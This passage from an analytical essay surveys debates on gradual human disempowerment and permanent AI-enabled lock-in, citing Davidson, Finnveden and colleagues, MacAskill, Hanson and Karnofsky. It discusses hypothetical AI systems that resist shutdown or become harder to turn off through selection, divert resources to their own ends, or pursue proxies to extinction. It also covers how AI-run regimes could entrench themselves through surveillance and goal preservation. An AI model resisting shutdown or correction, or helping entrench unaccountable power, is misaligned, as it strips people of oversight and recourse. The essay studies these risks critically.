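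Davidson himself raised another possible exception, that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and does more complex work. Suppose researchers remove half of a system's faults each year, but its more complex work adds ten new ones. If it starts with 100 faults, it will have 60 after one year and 40 after two, and will settle at about 20. The system would then stay partly misaligned even though researchers kept removing half of its faults each year.

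He also imagined AI that gave people a tiny part of what it produced and diverted more than 99 percent to its own purposes. People would have to use it anyway, because anyone who refused would fall behind. Countries might want to stop this but fail to reach an agreement. A country would want its own AI to inspect a rival's code and training data before trusting the rival's AI to keep an agreement, but the rival might refuse for fear of spying. Davidson found the story coherent but unlikely.

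Jan Kulveit thought the debate needed a clearer definition of alignment. If "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thought people could still lose their influence to aligned AI. He accepted that the danger required misalignment only if "aligned" meant something much more demanding, such as acting on what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. Davidson replied that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. But Kulveit's first definition weakens the argument that partial misalignment can't last, because developers whose AI already does what they want have less reason to keep improving it.

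### Lock-in with a working off switch

Even if researchers solved the shutdown problem, so that every AI system stopped when its operator asked and never tried to prevent this, people could still choose to give up the off switch. They might decide that AI systems deserve moral consideration, or fear that a hacker or a rival on a company's board would use the switch at a bad moment. A dictator might want an AI successor that nobody could remove. A legislature might give AI systems a right to keep running, and if developers then built systems without an off switch, repealing the law would not add one to those systems.

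Selection could make AI systems harder to turn off even if nobody wanted that. Some systems might happen to be harder to shut down than others, for instance because of how they store their work. If operators shut down and replace a fifth of ordinary systems each year but only a tenth of the harder ones, and the replacements match the mix of systems still running, the harder ones would grow from 1 percent of the total to half in about 39 years. Methods for making AI systems accept shutdown might also fail occasionally. If each new generation of AI had an independent 2 percent chance of resisting shutdown, the chance of at least one failure in 50 generations would be 64 percent.

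Even if the switch works, companies might not be able to afford to use it. A company that stopped its AI to correct it could lose customers to companies that didn't, so each would wait for the others to stop first. This would be a weaker kind of lock-in, because the companies could still escape it by agreeing to stop together. People's control is already incomplete. Even if most voters in a democracy wanted a particular data centre to close, its owner's legal rights might keep it open.

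An off switch also protects only the people who can use it. A ruler with an army of obedient machines could order them to stop reformers, and to everyone else this would look much like the machines themselves resisting. Clarke's mechanism should therefore also cover opposition from people who control AI, not just from AI systems that nobody controls.

Opposition in this broader sense probably matters more for AI than it did for farming, which most people could not have given up without starving. People who depend on AI can replace a bad system with a better one without giving up AI. A lasting lock-in would also need something to block that replacement, and the most obvious candidates are the systems themselves and the people who profit from them.

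## How long institutions run by AI could last

AI systems, and the people who profit from them, might block reform for decades and still lose eventually. Rulers who meant their regimes to last forever have always failed so far, some very quickly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argued that AGI could break this pattern by making it technically possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. A later edition, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), sets out the full argument in three steps. The institution would have to preserve its goal exactly, carry it out faithfully and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

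### Preserving a goal

The founders of an AI-run institution could discuss their goal with an AI system at length, including many borderline cases, and store that system. The goal could be a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever one group of people would have wanted. Whenever a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the system and ask it. By contrast, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented since, and they didn't write down enough of their views to settle the matter.

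Stored data can decay, so the institution would keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose it keeps three, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong in a given year. The majority is wrong if two copies fail or all three do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03 percent.

If the institution repairs the bad copies from the good ones every year, a few extra copies make an enormous difference.

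| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | Chance the goal survives 1,000 years | Chance it survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | practically none |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of an error that hits every copy at once would cut the chance of surviving 1,000 years to 37 percent at best, however many copies there are. Keeping copies on different continents prevents a meteor from destroying them all, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes in reasoning. Identical AI systems that hear the same persuasive but faulty argument will probably all accept it, so a vote among them won't catch the mistake. Error correction can keep each copy running exactly as its designers built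 it, but that doesn't guarantee it will draw the right conclusion from something new.

### Carrying it out

Finnveden and colleagues think that the founders of a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. The founders would need only human-level systems, and without rivals they could use slow, expensive ones and spend years studying how they work. The founders might also accept an AI whose values were only close to their own, because the alternative is to rely on many generations of people who may care less and less about the founders' goal.

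An AI system might change its goals as it keeps learning about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reset its systems often and have copies that know less supervise those that know more. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original system, present the arguments to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If the copies disagreed, it could choose something safe and keep its systems away from the question in future. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or even technology. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this could keep even an incoherent set of values stable, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

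### What has ended past regimes

Foreign powers have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government, or an alliance that nobody could challenge, would remove these threats.

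Rulers also die, and their successors may want different things. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not die, and medicine might stop people from ageing. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so most must lose power in other ways.

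Social change is harder to prevent by force, and new technology can cause it. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would become rarer once little was left to invent. They would also matter less if one group were already so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

A regime with loyal machines as its soldiers and police would be less threatened by internal revolt, and it could also use machines to watch everyone. In 2022, eight Nvidia chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, a full-time AI observer for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to $7 trillion. Computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade,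 so surveillance on this scale may not stay unaffordable for long. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

Natural disasters look like a smaller problem. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance of getting through a million years without such a disaster would be 37 percent. An AI-run institution should do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly through dust that blocks the sun, and machines could run without sunlight on nuclear power.

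This reasoning depends heavily on the assumptions that the institution has unrivalled military and economic power and that its AI systems stay loyal to its goal. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution they could never change, and that most people might come to agree about values after enough thought. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals than that an institution could store those goals or defend itself. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely.

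### From drift to design

Nobody in Part I of Christiano's story builds anything like this. His companies, police forces and legislatures pursue many different proxies, and no central power defends them all. Any one proxy might last only a few years. People's lack of influence could last longer, and it doesn't require exact copies of anything. An economy could repeatedly replace its products, leaders and measures of success without ever giving people their influence back. As Sahoo argued, governments might never find it worthwhile to rebuild lost human expertise, even if nobody had planned to lose it. But no central power would restore the old arrangement after an upheaval. If a war or an invention made people's work valuable again, the only obstacle to their regaining influence would be the separate efforts of those who had gained from the arrangement.

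Drift could make a planned institution easier to set up. Governments that automate their armies, police and surveillance to keep up with their rivals are building much of what such an institution needs, and a small group might later take control of these systems. Finnveden and colleagues note that the institution wouldn't have to be stable from the beginning. A dominant power could first make it stable enough to last a few decades, use that time to extend its life to centuries, and decide only gradually which values to preserve. Rapid change might lead even leaders who cared only about their own lifetimes to start this process. They might set up central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on AI just to survive the upheaval, and making those arrangements last much longer might then take little extra effort.

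The institution needs aligned AI, which nobody in Christiano's story can build. Alignment becomes easier only when rivals no longer force everyone to hurry, but that rivalry drives the drift. So one side would have to win, or the main powers would have to agree to stop competing, before anyone could build the institution with much care. Finnveden and colleagues think that if researchers never solved alignment and companies kept building more capable AI anyway, the result would more likely be rule by misaligned AI than ordinary human politics. They don't discuss whether that rule would be stable.

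### From ten years to forever

The philosopher William MacAskill explains how a short hold on power could turn into a permanent one in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose the leaders of a world government can probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find ways to stay for another 20, and during those 20 they find ways to stay for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, their rule could become irreversible well before the technology for permanent control exists.

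How long leaders can keep power depends on how their risk of losing it changes from one term to the next. Suppose the first term lasts about ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in every term. They have a 35 percent chance of completing ten terms, or about 10,000 years, but they are certain to lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

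According to MacAskill, such leaders could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and reload the original AI from time to time to check on its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He adds that two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it, so lasting institutions might not require a single world government. Defence might also become much easier than attack, especially between stars, in which case whoever settled a star system first could keep it.

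He also suggests that a dictator could stay in power without surveillance by filling the world with AI subjects who sincerely approve of the regime. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those systems want. The usual definition of lock-in hardly fits subjects who don't want to change anything, but nobody would be left to notice a mistake. The same could happen without a dictator if each generation designed the next to share its morals.

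MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through changes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary, he gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (a sharp acceleration in AI progress) will start within ten years. These are personal judgments, and the argument about escape velocity doesn't depend on them.

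### Rivals and surprises

A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection might then take over again, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution. Robin Hanson had raised a similar doubt in 2022 in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality gives an agent neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change a great deal, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

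Error correction only partly answers Hanson. Programs often stop working properly even though every bit is intact, because the machines and other programs around them have changed. A perfectly preserved constitution could fail in the same way. Suppose it promises every person one vote, and people later learn to copy their minds. If someone makes a million copies of herself, the AI guardian must either give her a million votes or deny the vote to nearly a million people. Either ruling could change who governs, and the founders may never have had an opinion about which ruling was right. The guardian could avoid the question by banning the copying of minds, but it would have to anticipate such questions, and a rival that allowed the technology might overtake it.

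In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky also identified competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He could still imagine it ending if one country got AI a few months early and gained the equivalent of centuries of technical progress, or if the great powers divided up the galaxy and agreed to leave one another alone. Even if competition continued, it might not prevent lock-in, because it could fill the galaxy with whatever beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, and it looks more like Christiano's drift than like a planned institution.

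Karnofsky adds that societies that avoid lock-in remain at risk of it, and that even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. If the chance of permanent lock-in were 1 percent per century, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be 63 percent. Societies might learn to reduce that risk, but they would have to keep it low indefinitely, which would require some lasting institution.

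### How bad it would be

A permanent arrangement isn't necessarily a terrible one. Clarke listed four ways that Part I of Christiano's story could turn out:

- AI systems become vastly more powerful than people, who slowly die out.
- People no longer fall ill or grow old, but they have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
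- Life is better than it is today and people keep some influence, but they can use only 1 percent of the resources that humanity could have reached in space.
- People correct the proxies along the way and lead fairly worthwhile lives with help from AI, though they still miss part of what they could have achieved.

Clarke thought Christiano had the 1 percent outcome in mind, but saw no clear reason to expect it to be the most likely. He suggested comparing other systems that pursue a flawed measure. Academics, for example, must publish to get ahead. This does some harm, but much important research still gets done, and no clearly better system is available. AI systems that pursue proxies might lack the common sense and the checks and balances that limit the damage in human institutions.

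In the comments, Donald Hobson argued that the milder outcomes wouldn't last. He thought that a powerful system pursuing a measure hard enough would produce absurd results, such as a police AI that rewires people's brains so they never break the law. People would survive only if some system was trying to keep them alive, because any other system could find a better use for their atoms. On this view, a comfortable life under AI might last for decades and still end in extinction. Hobson assumes that the systems pursue their measures without limit and that nobody corrects them in time, which isn't the case in Clarke's most hopeful outcome.

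*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes low human influence from the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every decision, but they need institutions through which they can challenge decisions, revise goals and change how AI is used. Suppose the citizens of one country make almost no decisions but could take back control through a referendum that the machines would obey, while the citizens of another still make a third of the important decisions but have no way to regain control of the rest. People in the first country have less influence today, but the second country is much closer to lock-in.

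Waiting to see whether people regain their influence won't quickly show if the loss is permanent. If they have a 1 percent chance of regaining it each year, they have a 37 percent chance of still being without it after a century, even though they will almost certainly regain it eventually. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that anyone who claims the loss is permanent needs to explain why every realistic way of regaining influence would stay closed. They don't estimate how likely that is.

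### Lock-in that people might want

Karnofsky found lock-in frightening by default, but thought some kinds, such as permanent protection for human rights, could be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making some institutions stable against everything except changes that people endorse, such as those resulting from votes or moral reflection. It is hard to know what deserves to last. Persson and Savulescu (2024) note in *On the prospects of longtermism* that slavery would still exist if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent.

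MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that people may have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to prevent a far more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu doubt that permanent tolerance would do this safely, because a society that tolerates every view also tolerates people who want to end tolerance, and those people might win. Hanson sees the opposite danger, that any central power strong enough to keep nations from imposing their values on the world could impose its own. He suspects that values would converge faster under such a power than under open competition.

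A narrow rule would reduce this danger. An AI guardian that only stopped governments from cancelling elections would need far less power than one that enforced a whole moral code, and voters could still decide nearly everything else. But the guardian would have to judge what counts as an election, and voters would need a way to overrule it if it judged badly.
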